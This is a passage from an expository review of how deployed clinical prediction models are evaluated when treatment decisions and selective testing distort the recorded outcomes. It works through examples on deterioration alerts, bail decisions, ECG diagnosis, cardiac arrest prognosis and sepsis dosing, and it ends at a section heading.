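Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment. The old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC does not fall after deployment. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of it, the model is always self-fulfilling. Deploying the model is harmful if it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited. Neither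 result depends on how well the model did on the old records. Their simulations also produced harmful policies without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

In this setting the new policy changes the treatment of only one of the two groups, so an analyst who knows the old policy can work out what a change in AUROC means:

| Old policy | New policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
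| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the deterioration model in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the rule as a way to check afterwards whether a model that nobody evaluated properly did harm. They do not recommend the rule for new models.

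Their other main result is that, in the same setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. If a hospital finds its model well calibrated both before and after deployment, the model has not changed the outcome it predicts, even though the finding may seem reassuring.

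The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. Suppose radiotherapy did not help patients with slow-growing tumours survive, and the centre had stopped treating those patients instead. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of radiotherapy. The theorem covers only the predicted outcome, which here is survival. It also may not apply to models with many inputs, which the researchers leave to future work. If a model gives the same prediction to patients who respond to a treatment in opposite ways, it can stay calibrated because the gains and losses cancel out.

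If a model was calibrated under the old care, a group that now does worse than predicted is doing worse than it used to, and a group that does better than predicted has improved. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival and the actual figure is 20%, which should alarm the centre even though the AUROC has risen. This is a before-and-after comparison, though, so it can mislead if anything else changed at the same time.

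Refitting the model would remove even this warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After enough such deaths, the refitted model puts the chance for similar patients at 0%. The model is then calibrated to outcomes that its own predictions helped to cause. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no records showing that these patients could benefit.

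### Stating the treatment in the prediction

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient would ideally know the patient's risk both with and without the treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025) calls an estimate of either risk a *prediction under interventions*. It is the probability of a potential outcome, given what is known about the patient. In the deterioration example, the high-risk group's two risks are 40% and 10%, and the difference is the effect of the treatment. Sometimes one of the two is enough, because a doctor may not need to know how well the treatment works if the patient's untreated risk is very low.

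Most models are trained on records in which doctors had already treated some of the patients. Developers can include the treatment as an input, keep only treated or only untreated patients, or ignore the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that each choice has causal blind spots, which lead users to mistake the model's output for a prediction of what would happen if a patient were given or not given the treatment.

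When treatment is an input, switching it from "yes" to "no" and comparing the results can mislead users about the treatment's effect. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, with particular blood pressure and cholesterol readings, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. The drug is unlikely to cause the higher risk. People who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which is not one of the model's inputs.

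Suppose that women with her readings and a history of high blood pressure have a 20% risk without the drug and 15% with it, while those without that history have an 11% risk. If every woman in the first group takes the drug and none in the second does, the model will predict 15% for users and 11% for non-users, even though the drug lowers the users' risk by five percentage points.

Other inputs cause similar problems. In several models built only from heart patients, obesity was associated with a lower risk of death. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed it without being obese may more often have had another, more dangerous cause. Gaining weight would not have protected them. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model also adjusted for lung disease, which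 smoking causes, and so left out part of smoking's harm. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers initially took the result as evidence that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

Restricting the training data to one treatment group does not solve the problem. If PREDICT's developers had used only people who were not on blood-pressure medication, the model would still give the woman a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned from healthier people. A review of models that predict death among ECMO patients found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 of them was to inform decisions about starting it. Patients whom doctors chose for ECMO may differ from those still being considered for it in ways the models did not capture.

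If developers ignore treatment, the model predicts risk under "current care", the mixture of treatments in its training records. The pneumonia models did this, which is why asthma patients appeared to be at low risk. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a subtler version of this fault. Its developers ignored that some people began taking statins during the ten-year prediction period. A doctor may therefore decide not to prescribe statins to a patient whose score is low only because similar people later took them.

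To fix this, developers must first state which treatment each prediction assumes. They can then use data from randomised trials, which make the treated and untreated groups comparable on average but are often small and have strict entry criteria. If they use ordinary records instead, they must adjust for doctors' reasons for treating and assume that the records contain all the important reasons. Evaluating the finished model on such records requires the same adjustment and assumption.

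### How often clinicians act on alerts

How much treatment distorts the labels depends on how often an alert leads to effective treatment. In the simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the AUROC came close to 0.24 only when nearly every alert led to effective treatment. Available evidence from hospitals suggests that the rate in practice is lower.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch to warn of deterioration on its medical wards since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked what they did next. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They tended to take more action when they agreed. The researchers judged that the hospital best matched a scenario in which alerts prevented about 10% of bad outcomes.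 In the deterioration example, preventing 4 of the 40 cases in the high-risk group lowers the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.68. Colacci and colleagues likewise found that retraining CHARTwatch on affected records would change its AUROC by less than 2% each time, although the changes add up.

Before retraining, they also tried removing alerted patients who stayed well, since the alert might have saved them, and they suggest this may help. Removing them may preserve the ranking of patients, but it would badly distort the predicted risks. In the deterioration example, it would remove 90 of the 100 treated patients and leave only the 10 who deteriorated, so the retrained model would predict a 100% risk for that group.

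*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. How willing clinicians were to engage with an alert also depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the distortion of recorded outcomes can grow or shrink over time. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than other alerted patients, after adjustment. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff probably respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, and on better-staffed shifts. Comparing these two groups of patients therefore doesn't show how much the faster response helped.

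Few hospitals publish the figures needed to judge whether treatment has changed their model's measured performance. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that about two-thirds of studies of deployed models did not report how the model performed in use. Of the three that did, two reported marked declines and one an improvement. Without knowing how clinicians responded, a reader can't tell whether those two models had got worse or were preventing sepsis. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If staff ignore most alerts, a hospital cannot attribute a large fall in AUROC to successful treatment.

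### Monitoring a model that doctors act on

The most direct way to check a deployed model is to hide its output for some randomly chosen patients and score it on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such methods, calls these patients a hold-out set. The method assumes that doctors treat them as they would have before the model arrived, but doctors who have learned from past alerts may not. If the model works, withholding its output also harms some patients. To measure a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points, the hospital in the example would need to withhold about 92 high-risk predictions, and about 28 of those patients would deteriorate who otherwise would not. Ansari and colleagues think the ethical objection grows as staff come to rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care.

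Hospitals could instead track whether fewer patients deteriorate. That is what ultimately matters, but it is weak evidence about the model. Outcomes may not improve if doctors distrust accurate alerts or have no effective treatment to offer, and the season or some other change in practice may improve them regardless of the model.

Another proposal, close to Lenert and colleagues' original remedy, is to add the clinician's action to the model as an input. This assumes that the model's inputs include every important reason for clinicians' choices, which Ansari and colleagues say is rarely true of published models. Adding the action can even make predictions worse, because the model may, as with PREDICT, associate treatment with higher risk and raise its prediction for patients whom the treatment has just made safer.

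A hospital could also score the model only on untreated patients, since treatment didn't alter their outcomes. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 high-risk patients, chosen at random. Eight of the other 20 deteriorate, so the 40% prediction is still correct. But the AUROC among all 120 untreated patients is 0.66 instead of 0.70, because treatment has removed most of the high-risk group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore monitor calibration rather than the AUROC, and show that this works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded findings, doctors' choices are unrelated to how the patients would have done untreated. The second allows doctors to use information that is not in the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. The bias seems unlikely to stay constant while doctors are still learning how far to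 trust a model. The method also becomes slower as doctors trust the model more, because they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated.

Reweighting can recover the AUROC as well. If doctors treat 80 of the 100 high-risk patients, each of the 20 untreated patients counts five times, so their eight deteriorations count as the original 40. The hospital must know or estimate each patient's chance of being treated, and every group must include some untreated patients. The second condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, because doctors follow it more closely, and reweighting fails if they treat every high-risk patient.

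Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared such options for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could book a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. The researchers simulated a sudden worsening of the model and measured how quickly each method noticed. They tested three standards, each with ordinary records and with randomly assigned follow-up:

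- whether alerts and all-clears were right often enough overall
- whether they were right often enough within chosen subgroups
- whether predicted risks were too extreme for any type of patient.

Uncorrected monitoring was the fastest method in some simulations and among the slowest in others. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the corrected methods, and it needs no reweighting. Randomising follow-up helped only when the model had worsened for patients with appointments, of whom the ordinary records contained fewer. The researchers conclude that checking for extreme predictions in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. A hospital using this check doesn't have to randomise care, but it must still assume that the records contain every important reason for doctors' choices. The check is also harder to interpret than a familiar accuracy figure, and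 it can raise an alarm over a very small group or over a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

Ansari and colleagues' own method keeps all the patients and corrects the score. They first estimate how much the treatment changes a treated patient's risk, then combine that with the treatment rates before and after deployment to find the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the deterioration example, treatment lowers risk by 30 points and the share of patients treated rises from none to half, so the model's effect is −15 points. The corrected share of alerts that were right is

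observed share − (model's effect ÷ share of patients with alerts) = 10% − (−15% ÷ 0.5) = 40%,

which is the true figure. Similar formulas correct the other measures, including the AUROC.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 20 points instead of 30, the corrected figure would be 30%. The full 10-point error carries over because every alert in the example leads to a treatment that would not otherwise have happened. The error is smaller when alerts add fewer treatments. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so ordinary records often make a treatment look less effective than it is, and a correction based on them would understate a good model's performance. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

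The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients, and its estimates closely followed the true values. However, the simulated clinicians ignored the risk factors that they could see and the model could not, so the test left out the hidden reasons for treatment that are most likely to distort the estimate in a real hospital.

A hospital could reduce that risk by withholding predictions from a random group while it is introducing the model, before staff depend on it. It could then compare that group with the rest to estimate the model's effect, including whether patients benefit, without having to record doctors' reasons. If alerts affect patients only by prompting the treatment, the hospital could also work out the treatment's effect from this comparison. It could use that result in later corrections without withholding any more predictions, as long as the treatment keeps working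 equally well in similar patients.

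## When past decisions leave the outcome unknown

When past decisions determine which outcomes are known, it is hard to test a model on everyone it is meant for. A court testing a model that predicts missed court dates, for example, has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Judges tend to release people who seem safe, so the model's score on these defendants can be a poor guide to how it would do on all defendants. Similarly, banks never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and doctors may never learn what a test they didn't order would have shown. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as an example.

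Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on how studies misjudge a diagnostic test when only selected patients get a definitive diagnosis. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a quick test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors send all 170 flagged patients for a biopsy, but only a random 83 of the other 830. Those 83 biopsies should find about 2 of the 20 cases the test missed. Among patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to catch 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when it really catches 80%. It also seems to clear only 81 of 171 healthy patients, or 47%, when it really clears 90%.

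### What the records cannot settle

Suppose doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and 80 of those tested have it. The prevalence among all 1,000 patients could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 600 has the disease, to 68%, if all of them do. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because 60% of patients would still be untested.

The same applies to a model's accuracy. A model that is right for 340 of the 400 tested patients is 85% accurate on them, but its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 34% to 94%.

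Comparing two models can be easier, because an untested patient they agree about adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose a second model is right about 320 of the tested patients, and the two models disagree about 50 of the untested ones. The first model leads by 20 cases among the tested patients, so overall it could lead by as many as 70 or trail by as many as 30. If the models disagreed about fewer than 20 untested patients, the first would score higher whatever the missing results were. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove a more general result in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The records are sometimes enough to construct a rule that is more accurate than the existing one for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

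Often, though, the records do not even show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are available for a quarter of cases, half of them "yes" and half "no". A model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" do equally well on these cases. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first model is wrong in 87.5% of all cases and the second in 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is "yes", these figures swap.

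An analyst who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the hidden cases. Mansouri's method limits how far their odds can differ from those of known cases with the same recorded features. The odds of a disease are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. In the example of 400 tested patients, suppose that all 1,000 patients have the same recorded features:

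| Largest allowed difference in odds | Risk among untested patients | Prevalence among all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Factor of 2 | 11% to 33% | 15% to 28% |
| Factor of 3 | 8% to 43% | 13% to 34% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 8% to 68% |

The limit has to come from outside the records, so readers should be able to see how the conclusion changes with it.

Sometimes a hidden outcome can be recovered, for example when a patient went to another hospital. Mansouri also identifies which of these outcomes are most worth recovering for estimating how bad a model's largest errors are. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this way removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, while recovering 16% at random removed 16%. This method cannot help with a defendant who stayed in jail, because there is no outcome of release to recover.

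### Reweighting and filling in

The most common corrections rely on the assumption in the table's first row, that hidden and known cases with the same recorded features have the same risk. If this holds, an analyst can *impute* the missing outcomes (fill them in from similar cases) or reweight the known cases, as a hospital can when it monitors a model that doctors act on. In the biopsy example, doctors sent one in ten unflagged patients for a biopsy, so counting each of those 83 patients ten times restores the correct figures of 80% and 90%.

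As before, both corrections need overlap and records that contain every important reason for the decision. Suppose doctors chose those 83 patients because they looked ill, but the records don't show this, and the biopsies found 10 of the 20 missed cases instead of 2. Reweighting turns the 10 into 100, so the test seems to catch only 80 of 180 cases, or 44%. The uncorrected figure would have been 89%, much closer to the true 80%.

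The kind of selection also determines which measures of performance go wrong. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a model whose predicted risks were exactly right, then hid some of the outcomes in different ways:

| Cases with known outcomes | AUROC | Positive predictions that were right | Calibration appears |
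| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly hard to predict | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly easy to predict | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| All negatives, half of positives | 0.84 | 61% | Too high |
| All positives, half of negatives | 0.84 | 86% | Too low |

Evaluators therefore can't infer from a good AUROC on known cases that the predicted risks are right for everyone, or from good calibration that the ranking is right. Reweighting corrected all of these errors, but Corbin and colleagues had set the selection probabilities themselves, whereas a hospital would have to estimate them.

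A hospital doesn't have to estimate selection probabilities that it sets itself. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, so that an alert could advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital loses the results that the model was surest about, and the model's measured AUROC falls by up to 20% although the model has not changed. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of alerts, such as 5%, and counting each of the resulting tests 20 times. In the simulations this recovered the true AUROC. The estimate becomes less precise as the hospital withholds fewer alerts, but the only harm to patients is some unnecessary blood tests. Withholding warnings about deterioration, as the previous section described, is much harder to justify.

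Lenders lose data in a similar way when they retrain a model only on applicants it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that such a model can end up arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would have produced.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges notice things that never reach the court's files, such as a defendant's manner or who has come to support them, so reweighting on recorded features is risky for bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead make use of the fact that some judges release more people than others. Their method, called *contraction*, works as follows, here with invented numbers:

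1. Find the most lenient judge. This judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, so the court knows which of the 900 missed a court date.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. This one released 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 84 missed a court date.
3. Use the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and remove the 200 riskiest.
4. Count the missed dates among the remaining 700. If there are 60, the model's choices lead to 24 fewer missed dates than the strict judge's at the same release rate.

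Every number here comes from outcomes the court already has. The method doesn't require a record of everything the judges noticed, but the court must assign cases to judges roughly at random, so that both judges see the same mix of defendants. The method also can't evaluate release rates above the lenient judge's 90%.

A subtler limit is that the 60 missed dates result from decisions by both the lenient judge, who jailed 100 people, and the model, which then jailed another 200. If the model alone chose 300 of the 1,000 people to jail, it might pick only 60 of the lenient judge's 100 and release the other 40, whose outcomes nobody knows. Suppose that 50 of the other 660 people it released missed a court date. The model's total could then be anywhere from 50 to 90. It would still beat the strict judge unless at least 34 of the 40 missed their dates, which seems unlikely but can't be ruled out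 from the records.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also trained a model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. If so, a model that developers score by its agreement with judges gets a higher score for reproducing that noise. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes later work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives the earlier heuristics for such comparisons a firmer statistical basis and applies the new methods to a real criminal justice setting.

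Differences between judges can't help with defendants whom every judge would jail. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, proposes using the experts' consistent decision to fill in the missing label. This is reasonable when experts agree because they know something, but they may instead share a mistake.

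### Heart disease that an ECG does not show

Selective labels can also make a model rank patients backwards. Schubert and colleagues studied this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The syndrome includes heart attacks and *unstable angina*, in which the shortage causes no detectable muscle damage. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows many heart attacks clearly but can look normal in unstable angina. To see whether an artery needs treatment, cardiologists perform catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They do this only for patients they already suspect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer published a study of physicians' diagnostic errors in 2022, and decisions about whom to test raise the same problem of missing outcomes.

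Schubert and colleagues took three large models already trained on ECGs and trained them further on emergency patients who had catheterisation. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no definitive diagnosis, so the researchers tested how well the models predicted major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than random guessing.

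Suppose, for example, that unstable angina affects 10% of patients whatever their ECG looks like, and that another 20% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a heart attack. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they test 80% of those with unstable angina, who have alarming symptoms, and only 5% of the rest.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
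| Patients with disease | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Disease among tested patients | 80 of 125 (64%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Disease among untested patients | 20 of 875 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that those with a normal ECG are more likely to be ill. The opposite is true among untested patients and among all patients together. Reweighting by the ECG doesn't help, because it changes how much each column counts but not the 64% or the 30%. In Schubert and colleagues' own simulation, reweighting on the model's input left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378. Reweighting that also accounted for the symptoms behind doctors' decisions raised it to 0.638, and so did training only on the kind of disease the ECG can show.

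To try the second remedy on real patients, the researchers trained separate models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the data had undergone catheterisation, and evaluated them on the untested American patients. Models trained on different kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for major events. The AUROC was 0.310 for the unstable angina model and 0.517 for a model trained on all acute coronary syndromes together.

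Selective testing may not explain the whole reversal. In the Chongqing training data, heart attacks counted as negative examples for the unstable angina model, so it may have learned to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina. Such a model would rank patients backwards in any group, and this one had an AUROC of only 0.402 for major events even among catheterised patients. The three models trained on stents and bypasses don't have this flaw, but the researchers changed the outcome as well as the patients when evaluating them. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a major event can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. The mechanism is sound and the reversal is large enough to worry about, but we can't tell from the study how much of it comes from doctors' choices about whom to test.

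### Patients who died after treatment stopped

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and many are in a coma. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether they would have recovered.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one American centre. 620 patients regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital, and 340 had a poor outcome that doctors could observe. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The recovery rate is therefore between 26%, if none of these 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. Elmer and colleagues consider this range too broad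 to be useful.

Thirty-eight international specialists therefore reviewed the 1,431 cases, at least three to a case, in sessions that took 1,032 expert-hours. They saw a detailed summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued, using seven categories from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Clinicians in an earlier survey had identified a 1% chance as a relevant cut-off. In 36% of cases every specialist put the chance below 1%, and in 16% every specialist put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

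Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much it matters what a developer does with patients whose outcomes are hidden. They used records of 2,676 patients, including 1,650 with hidden outcomes, and trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those 1,650.

| Treatment of hidden outcomes in training | Main assumption | Hidden patients given a 1% chance or less |
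| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave these patients out | Known patients are representative | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | Records contain every reason for withdrawal | 31.0% |
| Count them all as "no recovery" | Doctors were always right to withdraw | 52.0% |
| Copy the most similar known patient | A similar enough patient exists | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate | All experts deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
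| Use the experts' average | Conflicting views can be averaged | 6.9% |
| Use the highest estimate | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
| Use cases where experts agree, on either side of 1% | Experts who agree are right | 10.9% |
| Use only cases where experts agree on 1% or less | Experts who agree are right | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | As above, and records contain every reason | 42.7% |

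All ten models had an AUROC of about 0.92 on patients with known outcomes, so a developer would have no reason to prefer one based on the usual test. But for 323 of the hidden patients, or about a fifth, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so rescaling the probabilities would not reconcile them. Some of the spread comes from a coding choice by Schoeffer and colleagues, who gave each expert estimate the highest value in its category. "Up to 1%" became exactly 1%, so a model trained on these estimates can easily predict a chance above 1%. But the models that used no expert estimates still ranged from 23.4% to 52.0%.

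*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to score such models. Of the 2,497 patients in the data, 1,068 had known outcomes. The other 1,429 had hidden outcomes, 867 because of withdrawal and 562 because of organ failure or another arrest. Shen and colleagues report results for the two groups separately. They use the AUROC and the Brier score for patients with known outcomes, and the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' mean estimate for the rest.

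Their neural network has two adjustable settings: how many times to count each known patient who did not recover, and how strongly to penalise differences from the experts on hidden patients. For comparison, they used XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | AUROC, known patients | Brier score, known patients | Average gap from experts, hidden patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
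| XGBoost, known patients only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, with experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural, known patients only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three neural models have almost identical AUROCs, but the Brier scores show how much worse the last one's probabilities are as a result of pulling its predictions toward the experts' views. Of the known patients, 726 (68%) recovered, so predicting 68% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.22. The strongly pulled model's score is nearly twice that, and the moderately pulled model's is slightly higher than 0.22, where higher is worse. Both models still rank known patients well, but their predicted probabilities of recovery are far too low.

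Much of this damage probably comes from the first setting. In the strongly pulled model, each poor outcome counts 32 times. Even without any pull towards the experts, a network that fitted such data perfectly would predict only a 22% chance of recovery for a patient whose true chance was 90% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 32 × 0.1)). The XGBoost model that learned from the experts' average had no such weighting, and its Brier score rose only from 0.120 to 0.173. The two goals do seem to conflict, but less than the most extreme figures suggest.

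The conflict has two possible explanations. The models used only nine clinical variables, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts also saw brain scans. Among patients who look alike on those nine variables, doctors may have continued treatment for the ones with better scans. If so, the high recovery rate among patients whose outcomes are known and the experts' low estimates for the other patients could both be right. Alternatively, the experts may have been too pessimistic. We cannot tell from these data which explanation is correct.

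### Whether agreement with experts is evidence

In 64% of the hidden cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, so the experts were not simply endorsing the original decisions. Their answers were also consistent, with a median change of zero when Elmer and colleagues presented 34 cases again at least a year later. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances below the 25–50% category.

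But that last check was fairly easy, because the experts saw information from the whole hospital stay, which may have included signs of recovery. Recognising obvious survivors also doesn't show that an expert can tell a 1% chance of recovery from a 10% chance, and decisions to withdraw treatment depend on that difference. By the rule of thumb given earlier, showing that the true recovery rate was below 1% would take about 300 patients with very low estimates, all of whom continued treatment and none of whom recovered.

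The experts also had reasons to be pessimistic. They knew the hidden patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in a field where patients with a poor prognosis usually die after doctors withdraw treatment, which seems to confirm the prognosis. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that both facts may have influenced the estimates. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did, either because they knew the setting better or because they shared the views behind the original decisions.

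Agreement with the experts is therefore evidence that a model reflects current specialist opinion, but weak evidence that it is accurate. Nor is it strong evidence that the model has learned to tell patients apart as specialists do. Most of the estimates were 1% or less, so a model can get close to them by giving every hidden patient a low figure. The strongly pulled network did much the same, giving uniformly low probabilities even to patients whom every expert had put above 1%. It also had the smallest gap from the experts, so a developer who chose a model on that basis would have picked it.

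Better evidence would have to come from patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. Elmer and colleagues mention studies from places where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing treatment. These places are a little like the lenient judge, but patients aren't randomly assigned to them, and doctors there may still treat less intensively when they expect a patient to die. Until such evidence is available, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest having models predict something developers can check, such as how experts judged similar past cases. A family could then learn that specialists disagreed about patients like their relative, instead of receiving a single probability of recovery that nobody can verify.

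## Estimating the results of decisions that were not taken

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care repeatedly adjust the doses of intravenous fluids and of *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Experts disagree about how much of each to give and when. Several teams have trained models to recommend these doses every few hours. To judge whether such a model would save lives, evaluators need to know how patients would have fared if doctors had followed its recommendations, but the records only show what happened under the doctors' own choices.

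*Off-policy evaluation* is meant to estimate the results of decisions that were not taken. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) defines it as estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on a patient's condition, and its *value* is the average result of following it, such as the share of patients who survive.

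### Agreement and matching doses

Agreement with clinicians can't show that a model improves on them, since a better model has to depart from their choices somewhere. Some researchers instead compare mortality between patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice and patients whose treatment didn't. This comparison can make useless advice look good. Suppose a model recommends no vasopressor for anyone, and the drug makes no difference to survival. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 400 are severely ill and 40% die. Clinicians give the drug to 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Mortality is then about 7% among patients whose treatment matched the advice and 35% among the rest, because most of the severely ill patients received the drug.

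| | No drug, as the model advises | Drug, against the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly ill | 27 of 540 died | 3 of 60 died |
| Severely ill | 16 of 40 died | 144 of 360 died |
| All | 43 of 580 died (7%) | 147 of 420 died (35%) |

Patients whose treatment matched the advice died about a fifth as often, only because most of them were less ill.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients to plot mortality against the gap between the dose a model recommended and the dose the patient received. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to favour the model. But choosing doses at random and never treating anybody gave similar curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the dose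 levels a policy could recommend were tiny compared with the largest ones, so for most patients a small gap just meant that the patient had received a small dose.

### Weighting the patients who match

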